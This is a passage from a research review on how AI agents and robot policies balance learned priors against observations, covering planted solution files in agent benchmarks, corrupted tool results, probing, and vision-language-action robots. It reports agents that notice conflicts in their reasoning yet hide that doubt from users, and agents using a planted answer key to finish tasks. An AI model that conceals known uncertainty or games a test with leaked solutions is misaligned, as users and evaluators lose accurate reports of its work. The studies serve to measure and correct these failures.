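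This is good evidence that the agents rarely refused openly. They could still have refused silently, since training against cheating might teach a model to ignore an answer key without mentioning it. The judge also had no specific category for cheating.

Changing the file's name is a better test of whether agents avoid the solution because using it looks like cheating. If they did, a more innocent name should have raised the rate of use, unless it also made the file seem less useful. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.1% of runs when the file was called "solution.sh" and in 37.5% when it was called "README.md". Higher reasoning effort led gpt-oss-120b to use the solution more often, in 46% of the runs where it saw the solution, compared with 18% at low effort.

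Other results don't help settle the question. When the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b just as it found the solution and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant, it used the solution in 53% of runs. When the task told it to find and run the file, it used the solution in 95%. Both prompts draw attention to the file, but they also suggest that using it is allowed.

A wish to avoid cheating is therefore unlikely to explain most of the Terminal-Bench result, though the design doesn't rule it out. That explanation is more plausible for AppWorld, where the researchers didn't try a more innocent description of the command. A fairer test would plant something an honest agent would readily use, such as a colleague's notes on the same bug.

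Engländer and colleagues suspect that training teaches agents to look for what they asked for in a tool's output and skip the rest, because the output in training examples nearly always fits the agent's plan. Giving gpt-oss-120b a dedicated file editor, which should make it easier to follow a familiar routine, raised its success on SWE-Bench but lowered its use of the planted solution from 17% to 11% of runs.

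### When a model prefers its own arithmetic

An agent can also ignore the result of a tool it called. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models that write and run Python code while solving maths problems. In one problem, a model had to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. Its program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18, the result of its own earlier reasoning.

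A language model checked more than 32,000 solutions. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong ones contained a conflict between the solving model's reasoning and the tool's output, and in over half of these conflicts the solving model followed its reasoning. For each of four models on each of four sets of problems, at least 15% of errors were cases in which the model ignored a correct output.

Looking only at wrong answers exaggerates this preference, because it leaves out cases where the model dropped its own mistake and accepted a correct output. Some distrust of the output is also justified, because the model wrote the program and may have written one that calculates the wrong thing. The 15% figure is more informative because it covers only cases where the model rejected a correct output.

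### Corrupted results that agents accepted

Agents also make the opposite mistake of relying too much on faulty tool results. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, secretly altered the output of three tools. In web search results, they replaced the right answer with an outdated or easily confused one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. In document summaries written by a sub-agent (a second model), they replaced a main claim with a false one. In the output of a code tool, they changed each number by a factor of up to 2 and sometimes reversed its sign.

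The table gives averages over 14 models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models. The last column covers only questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted the false result | Adopted it despite knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
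| Code tool | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after searching. Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, had the same problem in a smaller search test. They adopted the false answer about half the time, and did so on 33 to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly on their own.

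Some of this trust is reasonable. Suppose a model's own arithmetic is right 90% of the time, and a code tool returns a wrong number once in 10,000 runs. When they disagree, the odds are about 1,100 to 1 that the model made the mistake. An ideal observer would accept the tool's number and fail this test, because the researchers had rigged the tool. The rigged search was especially hard to detect because the researchers planted the same false answer in the results of every search on a question. A second search therefore seemed to confirm the first, although it added no independent evidence.

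This defence doesn't cover results that make no sense, such as search results that named "11" as the German chancellor. Models adopted unrelated answers like this 12.6% of the time. When the code tool's numbers were wrong by a factor of more than 2, models adopted them 24.5% of the time.

Whether models accept a result also depends on how it arrives. Six models adopted 40.2% of corrupted calculations that came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the same numbers came in a message from the user. A code tool does deserve more trust than a user's arithmetic. However, the conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to use, so the gap may not be due to the source alone.

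Tools that analyse images make mistakes even when no one has tampered with them. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-30B tools for tasks such as reading text, detecting objects and cropping, and asked it for its best answer before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time.

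One sample contained 802 tool calls whose output an AI annotator could check against the image. In 309 of these, the output was wrong and the model's answer before the call was right. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those 309 cases (13.9%), so it usually kept its correct answer. The percentage is rough because two rounds of annotation disagreed on 35% of the sample.

A direct contradiction had a much larger effect. Another experiment paired photographs of an object with a line of text written to look like a detector's report. When the report listed the object as present, the model gave an average probability of 0.993 that it was visible. When the report listed it as absent, the average fell to 0.142. The odds went from about 140 to 1 in favour to about 6 to 1 against.

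An ideal observer would react this strongly if the detector were right about 97% of the time, whether or not the object was there. In the annotated sample, at least 309 of 802 outputs (39%) were wrong. The comparison is rough because that sample covers several tools and the annotations are unreliable, but the model almost certainly gave the report too much weight.

### Noticing a conflict and keeping quiet

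Agents often pass on a tool's result even when their reasoning indicates that it may be wrong. Yang and colleagues examined runs in which two Qwen3 models had adopted a corrupted calculation. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96% of these runs and gave the correct value in 64 to 73%. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer 30B.

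An agent may be justified in accepting the tool's number, but it should not hide the disagreement from the user. Even an observer that puts the odds at 20 to 1 that the tool is right has a doubt worth reporting.

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (October 2026) studied such conflicts in complete agent systems: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands with GPT-5, Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.5-27B, and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron agent. In one setting, the agent received two contradictory passages. GPT-5's accuracy was 3%, compared with 58% on the same kind of question when the passages agreed. If one of the contradictory passages was right, choosing between them at random should have given much higher accuracy, so part of the drop may come from how the answers were selected or scored.

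In the other setting, agents did long research tasks on which the underlying model had started with a confident false belief. On MoNaCo, a set of questions that take many steps to answer, GPT-5 scored 30% on these tasks and 50% on others. On BrowseComp, which requires difficult web searches, Qwen3.5-9B scored higher on these tasks than on others, at 14% against 3%. The two groups contained different questions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the belief.

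The agents rarely reported uncertainty. When GPT-5 started a MoNaCo task with a false belief and ended with a wrong answer, it acknowledged uncertainty only 1.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 13.9% of the time, although it was very good at identifying conflicts during BrowseComp tasks. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, mentions of the right answer were most common in the first tenth of the run. In these cases the agent had at least come across the right answer before moving on, though a mention doesn't prove that it took the answer seriously. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents learn not to report uncertainty from tests that give credit for lucky guesses but none for admitting doubt.

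### Missed, or seen and not used?

When an agent acts against its observations, it may have missed them or failed to use them. Some evidence suggests that models detected corrupted calculations. Yang and colleagues trained probes on the internal states of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B, and the probes distinguished corrupted outputs from correct ones almost perfectly. But some corruptions, such as a reversed sign, were easy to spot, so the probes don't show that the models had identified every wrong number as wrong.

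*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose between actions. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B moved through a small grid with obstacles. They saw only the neighbouring cells but kept a record of the cells they had already seen. The models often went back and forth between the same places. In 34 to 58% of the situations tested, depending on the model, the model chose a worse move while a probe trained to read the remaining distance to the goal identified the best one. When the models chose a worse move, the probe identified the best one at least 95% of the time.

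The result was weaker in a simulated online shop, where the probe identified the better of two products to click in 79 to 89% of the cases the models got wrong. Guessing would be right in 50%.

The researchers trained the grid probes on correct distances they had calculated, so the probes may have combined facts about the map that the models kept separate. Changing the hidden states provides stronger evidence. When Luo and colleagues pushed them towards the action the probe ranked best, Qwen2.5-7B's success on the grid rose from 14% to 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 59% to 68%. The information could therefore influence the choice, but it did so reliably only when they pushed along directions learned from how the hidden states change when one action is better than another. Pushing along the probe's own direction had little consistent effect.

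Invented web elements are harder to explain. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a list of the actions available on each live web page and asked it to choose one. It chose an action that wasn't on the list in 32.6% of 2,071 steps. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, although it could have clicked "Shop". Many websites have a search box, so this looks like a prior overruling the list.

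A probe could often predict such an error before the model wrote anything. Given one step that would go wrong and one that wouldn't, it ranked them correctly 80% of the time. Steering the model along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. That would reduce invented actions from about 33 to about 10 per 100.

This shows that the model's errors were often predictable early, but not why they happened. The probe may have detected that a page was unusual or the list confusing, which would also fit a failure to read the list. Both the probe and the steering worked much less well after a small change in the list's format. Changing individual parts of the network fixed at most 8.9% of the errors, so Aghzal and colleagues found no single place where the prior overrides the evidence.

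The agent relied on its own history. In about half of the valid steps, it had used the same element earlier in the task. Even with its internal representation of the list scrambled, the model could recover the element from the record of its past actions. This habit helps until the page changes, after which it is harmful.

The grid results are fairly good evidence of a failure to use information, at least in these small models. With the planted solutions, the failure may occur earlier. The agent had the text in its input, and gpt-oss-120b could follow the solution when it was in the task description. But if the agent never recognized that the file was relevant, it had no reason to reconsider its plan.

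### Trust that doesn't follow reliability

gpt-oss-120b was tested in both the study of planted solutions and the study of corrupted tool results. It used the planted solution in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs and 0.5% of AppWorld runs, but adopted 77% of the false search answers and 58% of the corrupted calculations. A general tendency to rely on either its prior or its observations can't explain these results.

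One difference is that the agent had requested the search results and calculations but found the solutions by chance. This fits the suggestion that agents learn to act on what they request. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models Xu and colleagues studied rejected outputs they had requested.

A calibrated agent would trust a source according to how often it is right. Yang and colleagues tested this by attaching reliability scores to corrupted search results and telling six models to take the scores into account. The models adopted the false answer 71.5% of the time when the score was 0.10 and 73.7% when it was 0.95. Even if the models were unsure what the scores meant, an ideal observer would have responded very differently to the two scores. The main fault is that the models' trust barely changes with reliability, which makes an agent look stubborn or gullible depending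 on the task.

### Remedies tested so far

A general instruction to favour either prior expectations or observations will fix some errors and cause others. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) prompts exploring agents to trust an observation whenever it conflicts with their expectations. This is sensible in an unfamiliar environment with accurate feedback, but bad advice when a search tool returns false answers.

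The table shows some more selective remedies. Except for the confidence rule, gating and steering, they consist of an instruction in the prompt.

| Remedy | Tested on | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare results with prior knowledge (Yang and colleagues) | Six models, web search | False answers adopted: 75.4% → 67.6% | Accuracy with correct results: 94.2% → 90.9% |
| Check conflicts with more tool calls (Yang and colleagues) | Six models, web search | False answers adopted: 75.4% → 70.0% | None measured |
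| Distrust tools that contradict the image (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-30B, false detector reports | Belief in a visible object: 0.14 → 0.46 | Almost none with true reports |
| Name unresolved conflicts (Sun and colleagues) | GPT-5 in OpenHands, MoNaCo | Wrong answers that admit doubt: 1.6% → 60.7% | Accuracy: 30.1% → 23.2% |
| Trust the code tool when confident in the code (Xu and colleagues) | Eight maths models, 4B to 32B | Accuracy: up 4.1 to 7.5 points | None in average accuracy |
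| Skip tool calls that seem unhelpful (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-30B and 235B | Tokens used: down by about a third | Little change in accuracy |
| Steer towards the better action (Luo and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, grid | Success: 14% → 30% | Requires access to hidden states |

Asking an agent to check conflicts works better when a further check can reveal the error. In Yang and colleagues' search test, another search returned the same false answer, so the instruction could do little. With the code tool, where a model can also redo the calculation itself, the same instruction reduced adoption of false answers from 40.2% to 30.4%.

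The rule for maths models uses the model's confidence while writing its code. Xu and colleagues take the highest probability at each of the code's n tokens and compute the geometric mean:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If C, the model's confidence in the code it wrote, is above a threshold, the method inserts an instruction to trust the tool's output and answer. Otherwise, it instructs the model to use the output to reconsider its reasoning. This is a step towards calibration, because trust depends on something related to reliability. But C doesn't measure whether the tool works, so if the code is sound and the tool is faulty, the method will instruct the model to accept a wrong number.

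Liu and colleagues' gate acts before the tool runs. They define the value of a call as

value = P(correct final answer if the call runs) − P(correct final answer if it doesn't)

No one can observe the outcomes with and without a tool call in the same run, so a small classifier, used as a gate on tool calls, was trained to recognise calls that had turned a wrong answer into a right one in a run that ended successfully. The gate reduced the number of calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question. Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy also rose by 1.65 points when the gate was trained on the same kinds of question it would face. However, the gate uses only the text of the run so far and can't predict whether a particular output will be false.

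Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of additional training to get agents to use what they find, but none increased the agents' use of planted solutions. One kind used exercises in which files disappeared and came back partway through a task.

Yang and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers under both correct and corrupted search results, which comes close to rewarding calibrated trust. The share of false answers adopted fell from 83.1% to 80.6% in Qwen3-30B, but rose from 68.8% to 71.3% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 67.2% to 68.1% in Gemma 4 31B. Perhaps the models had too little to learn from, because when a false answer is plausible and every search repeats it, a model can reject it only if it has already learned the right one.

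## Robot policies that repeat learned movements

Many robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction to movements. These robots often repeat a movement from training even when the image or the instruction calls for a different one. They do this despite receiving new camera images every few movements, which should make mistakes easy to correct.

### Learning by imitation

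Developers usually start with a VLM and train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot arm carrying out a task, often with a person steering it. Each recording has one instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", along with the camera images, the arm's position and the next movement at every moment. Training brings the model's predicted movements closer to the recorded ones. The trained model is a policy, the roboticists' word for anything that turns observations into actions.

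A policy's prior is a learned tendency to make a particular movement in a familiar scene. It comes from demonstrations rather than text, so it differs from a language prior. The policy reaches for the salad dressing at the back left of the table because the bottle stood there in the demonstrations. This prior can overrule the image, if someone has moved the bottle, or the instruction, if the user asks for the soup instead.

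Most of the studies use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for barely visible shifts in where the objects start. A policy can therefore score over 90% by replaying what it learned.

### Objects that have moved or gone

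When Zhou, Xu and colleagues removed the bottle of salad dressing and gave the usual instruction, the arm reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the arm grasped the soup. When they left the bottle in place and replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a random string, the arm still picked up the dressing.

These examples come without counts, but the benchmark also measures success after objects change places. On the Goal suite, success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 and to 38% for π0.5 (the π models are from the company Physical Intelligence). In November 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues ran the LIBERO-PRO tests on six policies in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, and its last two columns leave out the Long suite.

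| Policy | Original tasks | Objects moved | Different task requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| SmolVLA | 87.3 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| TurboVLA | 97.7 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 11.2 | 27.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 24.7 |
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 31.7 | 29.6 |

Some of these failures happen after the robot reaches the right object. On the Spatial suite with moved objects, π0 reached the right object 90% of the time but completed only 8.4% of the tasks, so most of its errors came after that point. The Object suite gives clearer evidence that policies repeat learned movements. On five of its tasks, the researchers swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. For all policies except π0.5, it closed at the requested object's old place in 796 of 800 attempts combined. π0.5 did so in 121 of 200 attempts and reached the moved object in 42.

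In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made seven milder kinds of change to the same benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the ten models they tested.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
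| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

A drop in this table can have causes other than a learned prior. A drop after a change of camera angle is weak evidence of a prior, because the new angle may simply make the image harder for the policy to interpret. The layout changes are more informative, because for several models adding objects to the table reduced success only a little, while moving the target reduced it a lot. The policies do use their cameras in some way, since success fell to almost zero when the researchers blacked out every view.

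### When the scene gives away the task

Fei and colleagues also left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) published exact figures for a similar test in *When Vision Overrides Language*. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further in *LangForce* and trained a policy, QwenGR00T, without any instructions. Each cell shows the success rate in percent, first with language and then without.

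| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 97.9 → 10.0 | 94.5 → 85.0 |
| π0 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 85.2 → 15.6 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 | 92.4 → 71.6 |
| QwenGR00T (trained without language) | 97.8 → 90.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 97.4 → 9.8 | 92.0 → 86.0 |

The Goal suite is different because all ten of its tasks start from the same scene. A policy that can't tell which task the user wants should succeed about one time in ten, and three of the four policies did almost exactly that. In the other suites, the scene mostly reveals the task. (Fei and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT's only large drop was on Long, which is hard to square with these figures.)

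Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction, a for a movement and π(a | v, ℓ) for the policy. The probability of a movement and an instruction occurring together in a scene has two equivalent forms:

p(ℓ | v) × π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v)

Dividing by p(ℓ | v) gives

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The factor p(a | v) is the vision-only prior, or how likely each movement is in this scene before anyone gives an instruction. The rest is the language term. For two competing movements, p(ℓ | v) cancels and the log-odds are again a sum:

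log-odds of a₁ over a₂ = log [ p(a₁ | v) / p(a₂ | v) ] + log [ p(ℓ | a₁, v) / p(ℓ | a₂, v) ]

The second term measures how strong the instruction is as evidence. If every demonstration in a scene has the same instruction, the scene alone predicts the instruction, so p(ℓ | a, v) equals p(ℓ | v) for every movement in the data. The second term is then zero, and only the prior is left.

Training therefore gives the policy no reason to use the instruction. As with images in VLM training, the most it could gain is the conditional mutual information, which here has an upper limit:

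I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the entropy of the instruction given the scene. It is zero when each scene always comes with the same task, and a policy that ignores the instruction then does no worse. If a scene has ten equally common tasks, the entropy is 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), and a policy that ignores the instruction does much worse.

A policy that ignores language can do as well on its training data as an ideal observer. The mistake appears only when a user asks for something else, and the demonstrations include no examples of how to carry out another request in that scene.

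Lian and colleagues also trained a vision-only policy for RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. It completed 44.6% of attempts on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with language. Both policies failed more than half the time, so handling the objects was evidently a bigger problem than identifying the task.

### Training the language term

LangForce adds a reward for movements that help to explain the instruction:

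log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

This is zero if the instruction is equally predictable with and without the movement. To estimate it, Lian and colleagues add 64 tokens that pass information from the VLM to the part of the network that generates movements. They process each example twice, once with the added tokens before the instruction and once with them after it. In the first pass, the tokens can draw only on the image, which gives the prior. In the second, they can draw on the image and the instruction, which gives the full policy. The robot uses only the second arrangement.

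This raised success from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark for policies trained on recordings of physical robots. Adding the tokens alone raised success to 57.5% on SimplerEnv, so most of the gain there came from the rest of the method.

It is less clear that the gain came for the stated reason. The implemented reward represents the movement with the tokens that precede the instruction. These tokens depend only on the image, so they can't contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks. The implemented reward is therefore at best an indirect version of the derived one.

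### Removing inputs and setting them against each other

In *Let It Be Simple* (June 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed one input at a time from a small policy with about 109 million active parameters. The table shows success rates in percent. Their "no image" condition probably removed only the main image, since the wrist camera has its own row.

| Input removed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
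|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 85.2 |
| Main image | 82.2 | 96.0 | 85.4 | 31.8 |
| Wrist camera | 92.2 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 53.2 |
| Instruction | 82.0 | 97.2 | 8.8 | 55.2 |
| Arm position | 33.8 | 18.2 | 44.0 | 2.0 |

On the Object suite, the policy can still perform the tasks when either the image or the instruction is missing, since the other can make up for it. This doesn't tell us which one the policy would follow if the two conflicted.

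The arm's position matters most, but because the policy needs it for control, not because a prior overrules evidence. Without it, the policy still predicted the recorded movements as accurately as the full policy did, but failed when it had to control the arm itself. When Chen and colleagues restarted failed attempts on the Object suite from just before the grasp, the full policy completed 94.4% of them, compared with 5.6% for the policy without the arm's position.

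In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter vision-language-action (VLA) model on short movements such as lowering an object. They then kept the instruction fixed and changed the image to conflict with it. They counted how often the arm ended up on the instructed side of its starting point; a random choice would score 50%.

| Image | Moved in the instructed direction |
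|---|---|
| The one recorded with the instruction | 98% |
| None | 63% |
| Another from the same scene | 66% |
| One from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

When the image conflicted with the instruction, the arm went against the instruction about two-thirds of the time. The instructed movement may have made little sense from the position shown in some of those images, but the arm should usually follow a command as simple as "up" or "down".

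Lin and colleagues blame the training data, in which one demonstration can contain hundreds of images, each paired with a movement, but only one instruction. They cut demonstrations into short movements, describe each in words, and pretrain on 33,000 of these movement-description pairs without images. Adding this step to ordinary pretraining gave an average success rate of 83.3% on physical robots, 45 percentage points above a policy with no pretraining. That gap includes the benefit of extra training in general, but pretraining without images also beat ordinary pretraining on its own.

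Fang and colleagues tested whole tasks by giving new, feasible instructions in LIBERO scenes. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of attempts and the object from the scene's original task in 65.6%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7% and 83.6%. In one group of tasks, the researchers then took the original object away. Average success across three policies doubled from 20% to 40%, so the policies had been able to do many of these tasks. (A less cluttered table may also have helped.)

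### Habits that the instruction triggers

A policy can respond to its instruction and still ignore where objects are. When Zhang, Li and colleagues kept a scene unchanged but requested a different object in it, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA always went to the place from the scene's original task, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 attempts. The instruction did change where the π models went, but they usually went to a remembered place, where the newly requested object had stood in its own demonstrations. π0 did this in 197 of 200 attempts, π0-FAST in 191 and π0.5 in 157.

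This may help explain a finding in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026). The paper reports that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 react strongly to empty instructions and to words for directions, but comparatively little when the instruction names an object that isn't there. A policy's sensitivity to words therefore doesn't show that it has checked the scene for the object they name.

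Zhang, Li and colleagues then examined whether π0.5 could locate the moved object. Attention from the object's name followed it to its new place, at 6.4 times the average for the image. In π0, it didn't. The researchers next blocked each of the two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement:

- Through the image, where the image tokens first take in the object's name and the movement tokens then read the image.
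- Directly, where the movement tokens read the instruction themselves.

By a strict count, the unmodified π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With objects in their usual places, π0.5 still reached them in 199 of 200 attempts when the direct route was blocked. So π0.5 had located many of the moved objects and was already using that information, but it usually went to the remembered place anyway, which makes this a case of underweighted evidence. π0 never reached the moved object with either route blocked, which looks more like weak evidence.

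The correction they propose treats the two routes separately. Let m be the policy's predicted adjustment to a movement, g the part of m that disappears without the route through the image, and d the part that disappears without the direct route. The corrected adjustment is

m + 5g − d

Measuring g involves blocking only the object names and the main camera. On the Object suite with moved objects, π0.5's success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while its rate on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method didn't help with the barbecue sauce, whose name the model barely connected with the right bottle.

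Fang and colleagues' correction is contrastive decoding applied to movements:

corrected movement = movement without the instruction + ω × (movement with it − movement without it)

With ω = 1.5, this is the usual formula with α = 0.5. On their own test, it raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%. But Zhang, Li and colleagues found that it lowered average success from 31.7% to 29.6% when objects had been moved. Correct reaches for the alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the arm mostly went to the butter, which was now where the soup had been. Strengthening the instruction helps when the scene triggers a learned movement, but it can reinforce the movement if the instruction itself is the trigger.

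### Measuring the image's effect as the arm moves

How much a policy relies on its cameras can change within a single task. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) proposes measuring this reliance at every step. The policy runs once normally, once with the image set to zeros and once with the arm's position set to zeros. The image's causal effect is estimated as the size of the difference between the movements from the first two runs. If this effect is below a threshold, the method adds 8% of the difference to the normal movement, along with a small stabilising term based on the arm's position.

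By this measure, the image accounted for about 30% of the combined effect of image and arm position for the policy X-VLA on LIBERO, but 93% in one SimplerEnv setting. For π0.5, the image's share changed around the times the gripper opened and closed.

A small effect doesn't necessarily mean that the policy neglects the image, because a new image may add little useful information while the arm crosses empty space. As in contrastive decoding, the artificial input can also distort the comparison. Still, the correction raised π0.5's average success on LIBERO from 96.25% to 97.5%, and reversing its direction lowered success to 95.05%. On a physical two-armed robot with a policy built on Qwen3-VL-4B, the correction raised success from 56.5% to 75.3%. These tests didn't put a learned movement in conflict with the image, so they show better control but not that the method overcomes a prior.

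### Physical robots

Policies on physical robots also fail to follow unusual instructions. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked policies to pick up a visible object other than the scene's original target, both in simulation and in physical tests. All the policies mostly picked up the original target, even though probes could recover the requested one from their internal states. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which includes a test on a real arm, concludes from six architectures that the scene determines the movement and that language matters only when the scene is ambiguous.

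Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a physical Franka arm with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and one demonstration of each alternative. With three identical cups in a row, the model went for the left cup in 20% of the attempts where it was asked to, and for the right cup in 30%. The demonstrations give prior odds of 20 to 1 for the familiar cup over each alternative, but a clear instruction should far outweigh those odds.

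Adding one or two demonstrations of each task made a large difference. Across four alternative tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two. With Fang and colleagues' correction, it succeeded in 8, 20 and 30. Lian and colleagues likewise recommend collecting demonstrations of several tasks in the same scene. When they did this using a physical arm and four vegetables, a policy trained the ordinary way succeeded in 71 of 120 attempts, and one trained with LangForce succeeded in 97.

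The percentages from simulation depend on how predictable the demonstrations are, so they don't carry over to other datasets. On varied recordings from physical robots, Lian and colleagues' vision-only policy had a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 with language. They call these errors comparable, but the first is about 60% higher, so the instruction evidently added information that the images lacked.

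The evidence that policies rely on remembered places is narrower still. The tests with moved objects all took place in simulation, and each object requested in LIBERO's Object suite stands at one of only two fixed positions. A policy trained with objects in many places would be much less likely to associate an object with a particular place. In Fang and colleagues' physical tests, the objects changed position at random, so π0.5 couldn't have relied on a remembered place, but it still often reached for the familiar object.
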